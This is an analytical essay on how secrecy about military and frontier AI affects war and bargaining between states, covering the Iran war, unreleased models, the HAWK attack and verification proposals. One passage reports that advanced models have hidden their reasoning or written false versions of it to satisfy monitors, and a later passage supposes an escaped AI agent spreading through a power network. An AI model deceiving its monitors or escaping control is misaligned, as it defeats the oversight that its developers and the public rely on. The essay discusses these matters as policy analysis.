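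Even a visible success is hard to credit to AI. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes how Ukraine used a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. It links this combined intelligence to precise long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. But Ukraine had also just received accurate American rockets, and the Russian troops in Kherson depended on a few crossings over the Dnipro river. A foreign government studying the battle could not tell how much the software contributed.

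### The war with Iran

American officials have said more about AI in the war with Iran than governments usually say about a weapon in use. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) collects their statements. At a Palantir conference two weeks into the war, the Pentagon's AI chief explained that Maven combines radar signals, intercepted messages, and satellite and drone images. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

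A rival could not work out from this how much stronger AI had made the United States. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of those targets American forces would have found and struck in the same time without it. The head of Central Command confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" but named none, and in late March Chatham House still considered it unclear how far the military was using Maven. Journalists published detailed accounts of what Claude did inside Maven, but Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) judged at least one of them inaccurate. What Iran learned about Claude's weaknesses may also be going out of date, because the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

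The war also exposed a weakness in the data that American targeting relies on. On 28 February an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. Satellite pictures suggest that a fence was put up between them some time between 2013 and 2016, so the American records were about a decade old. It is unclear whether AI played any part. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list that had not had adequate human supervision, while officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The Americans were ignorant of the building's current use even though Iran had not hidden the school.

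The best-documented misjudgement of an enemy's strength in this war concerned cheap drones. Iran's Shahed drones have motorcycle engines, and some are partly styrofoam. By mid-March Iran had fired more than 3,000 missiles and drones at America's Gulf allies. The defenders intercepted most of them, but some hit bases, refineries and expensive radars. Kateryna Bondar, who has studied Iranian drone warfare at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in The Irish Times' *The US has been caught off guard* (2026) that American planners seemed to have treated the threat as specific to Ukraine, where Russia had used the same drones for years.

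The mistake was costly. In the first 16 days, the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriot missiles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The missiles cost $3.4 million each, or about $5.8 billion in total, enough to buy about 165,000 drones at $35,000 each. Gulf states then turned to Ukraine, which shoots down more than 90 percent of the Shaheds that Russia fires and makes interceptors for as little as $1,000.

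This does not show that the United States misjudged Iran's AI. Some Shaheds may use computer vision to find their targets, but the drones did their damage mainly because they were numerous, cheap and hard to see on radar. Iran had not kept them secret, either. Dana Stroul, a former Pentagon official, said that Central Command had understood how Iran might escalate but that Donald Trump and his inner circle apparently had not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* similarly finds that American analysts predicted much of what happened but had little influence on the decision to fight.

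Iran's resolve was harder to know in advance. Its commanders warned repeatedly that they would hit American bases across the region, but they would have said the same if Iran had meant to hold back. Trump later said he was surprised that Iran "attacked countries that were not attacking them". American leaders could have counted the drones, but they had no such way to check whether Iran would risk a wider war by using them on its neighbours. Iran also seems to have held some strength in reserve. Two weeks into the war, analysts noted that it had made little or no use of its most advanced missiles or of a jet-powered Shahed drone that flies at 550 kilometres an hour, three times as fast as the common model.

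CISS argues that AI makes leaders overconfident by turning fragmentary intelligence into neat rankings and probabilities. That could happen, but the public record of the Iran war contains no AI forecast that persuaded anyone to attack. American media reported that the chairman of the joint chiefs had warned the White House about a long war, though Trump denied it and said his top commander expected an easy win. If the reports are right, the people with the most access to military AI were the more cautious ones. *Trump misread Iran in a classic case of 'overconfidence'* (Toft, 2026) places the war in a long line of wars that leaders began with too much faith in their own judgement.

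Iran had reason to think it could hold out. Just Security argues that Iran had studied how the United States opens a war, expected strikes on its air defences, command posts and leaders, and built its forces to survive them. In July, nearly five months into the campaign, Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) concluded that the collapse or surrender Washington had hoped for had not happened.

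Those expectations look like mutual optimism. To show that this optimism caused the war, a historian would have to know what terms each government would have accepted in February, and show that both would have accepted some deal if they had known the facts. Washington might also have attacked because it did not trust Iran to keep any agreement, which would be a commitment problem instead. Cases like this can show that the conditions for a bargaining failure were present, but seldom that the failure caused the war.

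### Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies currently hold the clearest secrets about AI strength. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites more than two dozen sources who said that both firms have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

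Outsiders get occasional glimpses of AI companies' most advanced systems. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased system called "Model 2". In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that field. A foreign government reading the announcement could not test the claim.

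Such a government would also have to allow for the companies' motives. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to impress investors while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. They therefore had reason both to exaggerate and to play down what their models could do.

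METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, has come closer than any other outsider to checking how strong a developer's AI is. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff, though METR did not try the models itself. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

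This is Lindsay's problem of secret capabilities in a commercial setting. The evidence that would have made the conclusion believable was also useful to competitors, so the public got the conclusion without that evidence. Chinese analysts who distrusted METR would have learned little from the published version.

The conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out how uncertain that figure is. The first two rows below cover the speed of Anthropic's research in its August report, and the others compare how fast its models were improving with the pace before October 2025.

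| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| METR's main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (likely range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Most of METR's team, October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

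The August report is a small but documented case of a company telling the public less than it disclosed privately. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A foreign government that relied on the public version would have underestimated how close the company was to the threshold, though nothing suggests that Anthropic worded the report to mislead one.

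Anthropic's test scores are private information, known to the company but not to its rivals. Even the company cannot fully predict how its models would behave. Mills reports that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model that its maker cannot reliably control may be less useful to an army than one would expect from its scores.

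The bargaining models treat a state as a single player, but a company's secret is a state's private information only if the government knows it. If Washington knows no more than Beijing about Anthropic's best model, the two governments are equally uncertain about it, though a single confidential briefing could change this. The Chinese government may find it easier than the US government to learn companies' secrets, because Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services when asked.

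### Comparing the United States and China

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI usually start from models that anyone can test. Suppose the best public Chinese model is eight months behind the best public American one. If American companies' unreleased models are six months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' are two months ahead, the true gap is 12 months. If those hidden leads are reversed, it is four months. Each government can at best find out its own side's hidden lead, so two competent intelligence services could start from the same public figure and reach very different answers.

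Uncertainty about the pace of progress makes the disagreement grow. Suppose Chinese developers keep to the old pace while an American company speeds up. If the company moves 1.3 times as fast as before, its lead grows over a year by the equivalent of 3.6 months of progress at the old pace. If it moves three times as fast, its lead grows by 24 months. METR's team, with months of access to internal data, would not have been surprised by either speed. An analyst in Beijing without that access has no grounds for being more certain. American analysts face the same difficulty with Chinese companies, which may also be speeding up.

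Chips are easier to count than software, but chip counts are an incomplete measure of AI strength. American export controls rest on the idea that access to advanced chips limits what a rival can build, yet METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It judged that by October, AI's help with research accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase, although this estimate was subjective. A rival who had tracked Anthropic's chips perfectly would therefore have missed most of the change. Chip counts are better evidence of how many copies of a model a country could run, which would matter in a long war.

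Military adoption is the hardest of these to compare because the evidence about the two countries is so different. China can study how American forces used Maven in a large war, while the United States has mostly plans and publications to go on. The Belfer Center cites the Chinese military's goal of modernising by 2035 through "intelligentization", its term for adopting AI and related technologies, and researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations. It infers a possible long-term advantage for China from the close ties between the country's civilian companies and armed forces. That judgement concerns how quickly China could put new models to military use, and it is compatible with a large American lead today.

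Spending is only a rough guide to a rival's AI strength. The Belfer Center gives an estimate that military spending on AI worldwide doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. Such totals depend on what counts as AI, and a more expensive system may not perform better in combat.

Beijing probably shares some of Washington's uncertainty about China's military AI. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its commanders have never seen how their software performs against an enemy trying to fool it. Exercises will have given them some private information, such as which systems fail in bad weather or when an opponent jams their communications. The two governments are closer to equally uncertain about how the systems would perform in a war over Taiwan. American commanders have more experience, but they gained it against Iran, whose air defences and electronic warfare are much weaker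 than China's.

Estimates of the gap between rivals' AI models are a poor guide to each side's chance of winning a war, which is an input to bargaining models of war. A 12-month lead could be decisive in finding flaws in an enemy's networks but make almost no difference to how quickly a shipyard repairs a destroyer.

### A secret that publication destroyed

In July 2026 Anthropic showed unusually clearly how fast a capability found by AI can lose its value. The case involved HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or published a piece of software. HAWK was a candidate for an American government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

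Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000. HAWK depends on a geometric pattern called a lattice, and the model found a symmetry in it that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, which exists only as a test target, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would have made it uncompetitive. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July. HAWK's team confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

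For several weeks before that, only a small group knew of the discovery. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and had given advance copies to the American government and companies. No state gained anything, because nobody was using HAWK to protect real messages. But the same discovery about a widely used signature scheme would have been valuable private information, though only for a very short time.

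HAWK was dropped overnight only because it was still a candidate, and users lose nothing when a candidate is dropped. Replacing a scheme that banks, armies and software companies have already built into their equipment can take years, so a state that announced a way to break one would keep much of its advantage in the meantime. By the same logic that explained when states concealed or revealed capabilities in the Cold War cases, such a state has less to lose from disclosure.

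The HAWK attack was also easy to verify, since anyone could run the published code and see it recover a key. In the same project, the model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type. That attack is far too demanding to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking it before they were convinced it was correct. A government whose AI produced a result like the AES attack might not know for some time whether it had a new capability or a mistake.

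The holder of such a secret also could not be sure that no one else had it. Two human researchers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that a symmetry of the right kind would make HAWK easier to break, but not that an attacker could find one. A rival with a comparable model and $100,000 might have found one too and kept it secret.

### Leaks and spies

Governments can also gather information that their rivals do not publish. Iran used a network of agents in the Gulf states and commercial satellite images, and the Lowy Institute reports that it also acquired a Chinese spy satellite and used its images for missile and drone strikes. Russia reportedly supplied targeting intelligence. During the fighting, American-linked satellite firms tried to limit how much their images helped Iran, and one delayed its new images of the region by 14 days. Iran's sources helped it find radars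 and bases, which are visible to satellites, but would not have shown how Maven ranked targets or how often it was wrong.

Insiders can reveal more. The Axios report on unreleased models came from a leak by employees worried about safety. Every foreign government could learn from it that the models exist and that their makers struggle to control them, but it gave no test scores. Stolen test results would be more useful, and a stolen copy of a model more useful still, because the thief could run it as often as it liked and learn much more than a spy learns about how a tank fights by photographing it. The thief would still have to guess how the owner's armed forces use the model and what other software and data they combine it with.

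An undetected theft also creates a new secret, because the owner still believes it has a lead that it has lost.

A further weakness of spying is that it can prove a hidden model exists but cannot prove that none does. In the original single-offer game, A gambles only if its confidence that B is weak exceeds 40 percent. Suppose A is only 30 percent sure, so that without spies it would make the safe offer. Suppose also that A's spies would detect a strong B's secret programme half the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find the programme, A makes the safe offer. If they find nothing, A's confidence that B is weak rises to 46 percent, and it gambles. B is strong and undetected 35 percent of the time, so the risk of war rises from zero to 35 percent. If the spies could detect nine programmes in ten, the risk would be 7 percent.

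As with the imperfect forecaster, the same service would reduce the risk of war if A had been ready to gamble anyway. A service that missed most programmes would also do little harm to a cautious government, because finding nothing would be too weak as evidence to change the offer. A service becomes dangerous when it is good enough for leaders to treat finding nothing as evidence, because a rival's most important AI may be running in a data centre that looks like any other.

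## Proposals for making claims about AI believable

Most proposals for preventing a war over AI require one government to believe what another says about its systems or its plans. A useful test of each proposal is whether complying would be harder or more expensive for a lying government than for an honest one. If both could comply equally easily, a rival could not tell from compliance whether a government was honest.

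In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals about AI into four kinds. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a policy on military AI, or sink costs by building facilities for testing models. It can take on instalment costs, which it pays in the future, for example by accounting for the AI chips in its data centres. It can also take on reducible costs, such as investment in interpretable models, which it pays at the start but can later offset.

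These signals are not convincing merely because they are expensive. A government that planned to ignore the test results could build the same laboratory at the same price, and an interpretable model would be as useful to it as to an honest government. A public commitment would bind it only if somebody would punish it for breaking that commitment.

### Promising restraint before gaining a decisive advantage

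In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The fear is that AI could give it a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that would let one state get its way in everything and keep doing so. Patell and Guest are not sure such a lead is possible, but a rival that believes it is might attack to prevent it.

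In their game, state A is about to gain this advantage. A is either restrained or aggressive and knows which, while state B knows only the probability of each. A chooses a signal, which B sees before deciding whether to attack. Each side loses c if there is a war. If B does not attack, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it against B. An aggressive A gains V_D from using it and a restrained A gains nothing, while B loses V_B, which is larger than c.

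Suppose that each side would lose 20 in a war, and that if an aggressive A dominated B, A would gain 100 and B would lose 100. B will attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20 percent.

If A is restrained, it would accept a sunk cost of at most 20 to prevent an attack, because it would lose no more than that in the war. If A is aggressive, it would accept up to 120, because it would avoid the war and then gain 100. An aggressive A can therefore match whatever a restrained A would spend, so B learns nothing from the spending. Sunk costs can show resolve in a territorial dispute because the more determined state gains more from being believed, but here the dishonest state gains more.

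Tying hands can work by removing A's incentive to break a promise, though not by revealing what kind of state A is. Suppose A promises restraint and incurs a penalty only if it breaks the promise. An aggressive A would still break it and gain 70 if the penalty were 30, but would gain nothing if the penalty were 100 or more. B can then safely hold off without knowing which kind of state it faces.

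| Signal | When A pays | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | B learns nothing |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | B learns nothing |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Prevents war if the penalty is at least 100 |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Prevents war if the deposit is at least 100 |

It is hard to find a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states would have few ways to punish a country that dominated them. Financial penalties would also become less of a deterrent. If powerful AI made the American economy ten times as large, a deposit worth 2 percent of today's output would be worth only 0.2 percent of the new total.

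A restrained president may also have an aggressive successor, or become aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest calculate that B will attack despite A's signal if the chance of such a change is greater than c / V_B, which is 20 percent in the example. But this is a problem only if the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government. A penalty of 100 would stop the successor as well, unless the successor valued domination even more.

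One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The United States would lose little by this if it were honest, but it could lose the chips if it attacked a rival, so the proposal passes the test. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host country and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

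Promises written into software are easier to evade. The United States could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that define how American models should behave. But anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply retrain it to ignore such a rule, so a dishonest government could publish the rule and use an altered copy. Weapons locked to work only within a set area would be harder to misuse, though rivals would have to check the locks and make sure the United States had no large stock of unlocked weapons.

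B may not need much reassurance if it also doubts that A will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that A would get it, and a 70 percent chance that A would then use it. The chance of domination is about 25 percent, which is high enough that B attacks. If a modest signal lowers the chance that A would use its advantage to 50 percent, the chance of domination falls to 18 percent and B holds off. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic than their game, in which A is certain to gain the advantage.

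### The dead zone for arms control

Inspectors could check some claims directly. But in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. AI is also used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that such access would expose many other secrets.

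Space systems and cyber tools share both problems, but ships and nuclear technology do not. Warships look different from cargo ships, so a rival can count them from a distance. Nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but it sits in a few dedicated facilities. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency who visits a power station learns little about the host's army. An inspector checking an AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it.

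In the earlier example of the bargaining model where the two sides shared the savings from peace, a strong state gained 0.1 of the disputed good by being recognised as strong. It would therefore refuse any inspection that reduced its chance of winning by more than 0.1. In the dead zone, every inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat reduces it by more than that. Honest states and cheats both refuse, so a refusal is not evidence of cheating.

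Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments should keep military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI instead of trying to limit AI itself. They propose a cartel of the leading states and companies. Its members would put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware or separate networks, and require them to produce explanations of their decisions that people can audit. States outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to get advanced military AI from its members.

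Design choices have created such differences before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos hardened against attack, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground and designed them to carry heavy loads. Observers could then tell the two apart, although neither government had made the change for that purpose.

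Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers, and a company that stayed out could lose their business. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

A watermark alone is not enough to make a claim believable, because a cheat can mark the systems it wants inspectors to see and run unmarked copies elsewhere at almost no extra cost. A mark proves that a system is military, but inspectors cannot assume that unmarked systems are civilian. Special hardware is more promising, because a cheat would need a second set of equipment and soldiers trained to use it. Vaynman and Volpe also want regular audits, but these would bring back some of the exposure that the cartel is meant to avoid.

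They accept that the cartel could work only if any secret lead gained by cheating would be short and of limited value. They also assumed in 2025 that the public would soon hear of major breakthroughs, because companies profit from announcing them. The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models than those they have released make that assumption doubtful.

### Counting chips

Compute accounting is less intrusive than examining a model because inspectors can count chips without seeing the software that runs on them. A state would declare its AI chips and where it keeps them, and inspectors would check the declarations against sales records and visits to data centres. CSET classes this as an instalment cost, but the declarations would be believable because they are harder to fake than to make honestly, not because of the expense. An honest state has to keep accurate records,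 while a dishonest one has to forge them, obtain chips that are missing from the sellers' books, and hide the data centres that house them.

Large programmes are harder to hide than small ones. Suppose a country has 100 sites that could hold a secret data centre, and inspectors visit ten of them at random each year. If the programme has only one secret centre, they have a 10 percent chance of finding it in the first year and about a 41 percent chance over five years. If the programme needs five centres, the chance of finding at least one in the first year is 42 percent.

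Patell and Guest explain that a complete check would have to go further, showing a rival both that the models it has heard of lack some dangerous ability and that there are no others. A chip count helps to rule out other models, because training a very capable model takes a great deal of computing power. It does little to show what the known models can do. It would also miss progress that comes from better methods, and METR judged that more computing power did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

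Some engineers want to build limits into chips so that the hardware blocks certain uses. Patell and Guest say this technology might still take several years to develop. Even then, a model without obviously threatening abilities might contribute to general research that leads to new weapons.

### Threatening sabotage

A harsher way to enforce limits is for rivals to threaten to sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to bombing data centres. No state would have to believe another's promises, because the threat of sabotage would make racing ahead pointless.

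The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing only if racing makes sabotage more likely. Suppose a rival's intelligence service raises the alarm 90 percent of the time when a state is racing and 20 percent of the time when it is not, and the rival acts on every alarm. Racing then raises the state's risk of sabotage by 70 percentage points. If the figures are 50 and 40 percent, racing adds only 10 points, so holding back gives the state little protection.

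Mistaken attacks are also likely. If one state in ten is racing, two-thirds of the alarms from even the better of these two services will be false.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence on a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. He adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might also be able to block an attack, which would give states a reason to move quickly and in secret. Mazarr expects each side to study the other with near-paranoid intensity.

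His alternative is for both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to make themselves harder to hurt by dispersing and hardening data centres, improving cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to run while damaged. *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

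The promise not to attack is cheap talk, as Mazarr largely accepts. Resilience is more useful because it works even if a rival is lying. In the single-offer game, defences that made B's hidden strength matter less in a war would give A less reason to gamble on a low offer, even though A would know no more about B.

Dispersing and hiding data centres makes them more resilient, but also harder for inspectors to count and for rivals to hold hostage. A state that is harder to hurt has less reason to keep its promises. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller makes the general point that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

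Mazarr's argument also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no state suddenly pulls far ahead. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If so, there is less time to build defences, though this does not refute Mazarr's assumption.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Diplomats usually start with confidence-building measures, modest arrangements for exchanging information and avoiding accidents. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

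The United States and China are trying to set up something similar for AI. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the talks. Five days later, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

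Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. Both points were still largely unclear on 11 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how alerts would work. He said the two governments planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

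Shared testing methods would help each government understand what the other's scores mean. But either government could still report false scores, since doing so is no harder than reporting true ones.

Messages sent through the incident channel could be more believable if states sent them early. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company and spreads through the network of a Chinese power company. If Beijing finds it first and Washington then calls it an accident, Beijing has little reason to believe this, because an attacker would say the same. But if Washington raises the alarm before Beijing notices, and explains how to remove the agent, it gives up access that an attacker would want to keep. A deliberate attacker would be much less willing to send that warning than to claim an accident after being discovered.

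If states agreed on a list of incidents to report, a failure to report one would also be informative. For example, if Washington had promised to report every escaped AI agent within a day, Beijing could treat an unreported escape as suspicious. Without such a list, Beijing could not tell whether Washington had broken a promise or honestly disagreed about which incidents were serious.

Regular contact also gives each government a reputation to lose. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. A government that sent a false alert would find it harder to convince the other side next time, so there would be at least a small penalty for lying. Patell and Guest add that continuing talks can provide fresh evidence about intentions after leaders change, but they see diplomacy mainly as a way to negotiate stronger measures.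 The penalty for lying would also be small compared with what a state might gain from a decisive advantage.

### When openness makes war more likely

Openness can alarm a rival by showing it how far behind it is. In the earlier example, B attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. Suppose B first thinks A has a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 30 percent chance of using it. The combined chance is 15 percent, so B holds off. If A then opens its laboratories and B sees that A is 90 percent likely to succeed, the combined chance rises to 27 percent and B attacks. To prevent the attack, A would also have to persuade B that the chance of its using the advantage was no more than about 22 percent, which opening its laboratories would not do.

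The same openness would calm B if it showed that A was far from success. States with small leads therefore have a reason to open up, and those with large leads have a reason to stay closed. If rivals understood this, they would take secrecy as a sign of a large lead, so the leader could not avoid suspicion by staying silent. But a state may also stay closed to protect ordinary military secrets, which makes its silence harder to interpret.

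Even measures meant to reassure can reveal a lead. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could get fuller reports on the Pentagon's most secret programmes if those programmes produced AI-designed weapons. They warn that rivals might infer from the announcement of such a rule that the weapons were coming, but they expect the benefits to outweigh this risk because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

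Openness may also reveal a state's weaknesses. Mueller points out that sharing technology and being open about its development can make rivals less suspicious but also better able to attack. The US–China talks already raise this problem. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials value the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Chinese negotiators expect American officials to use the talks this way, they have good reason to say little about either.

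The harm from openness depends largely on what a state discloses. Knowing the number of chips in a data centre would do little to help a rival defeat the software that runs on them, whereas a list of the software's errors would show the rival which decoys to build. The chip count is therefore safer to share, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the software would perform in a war.
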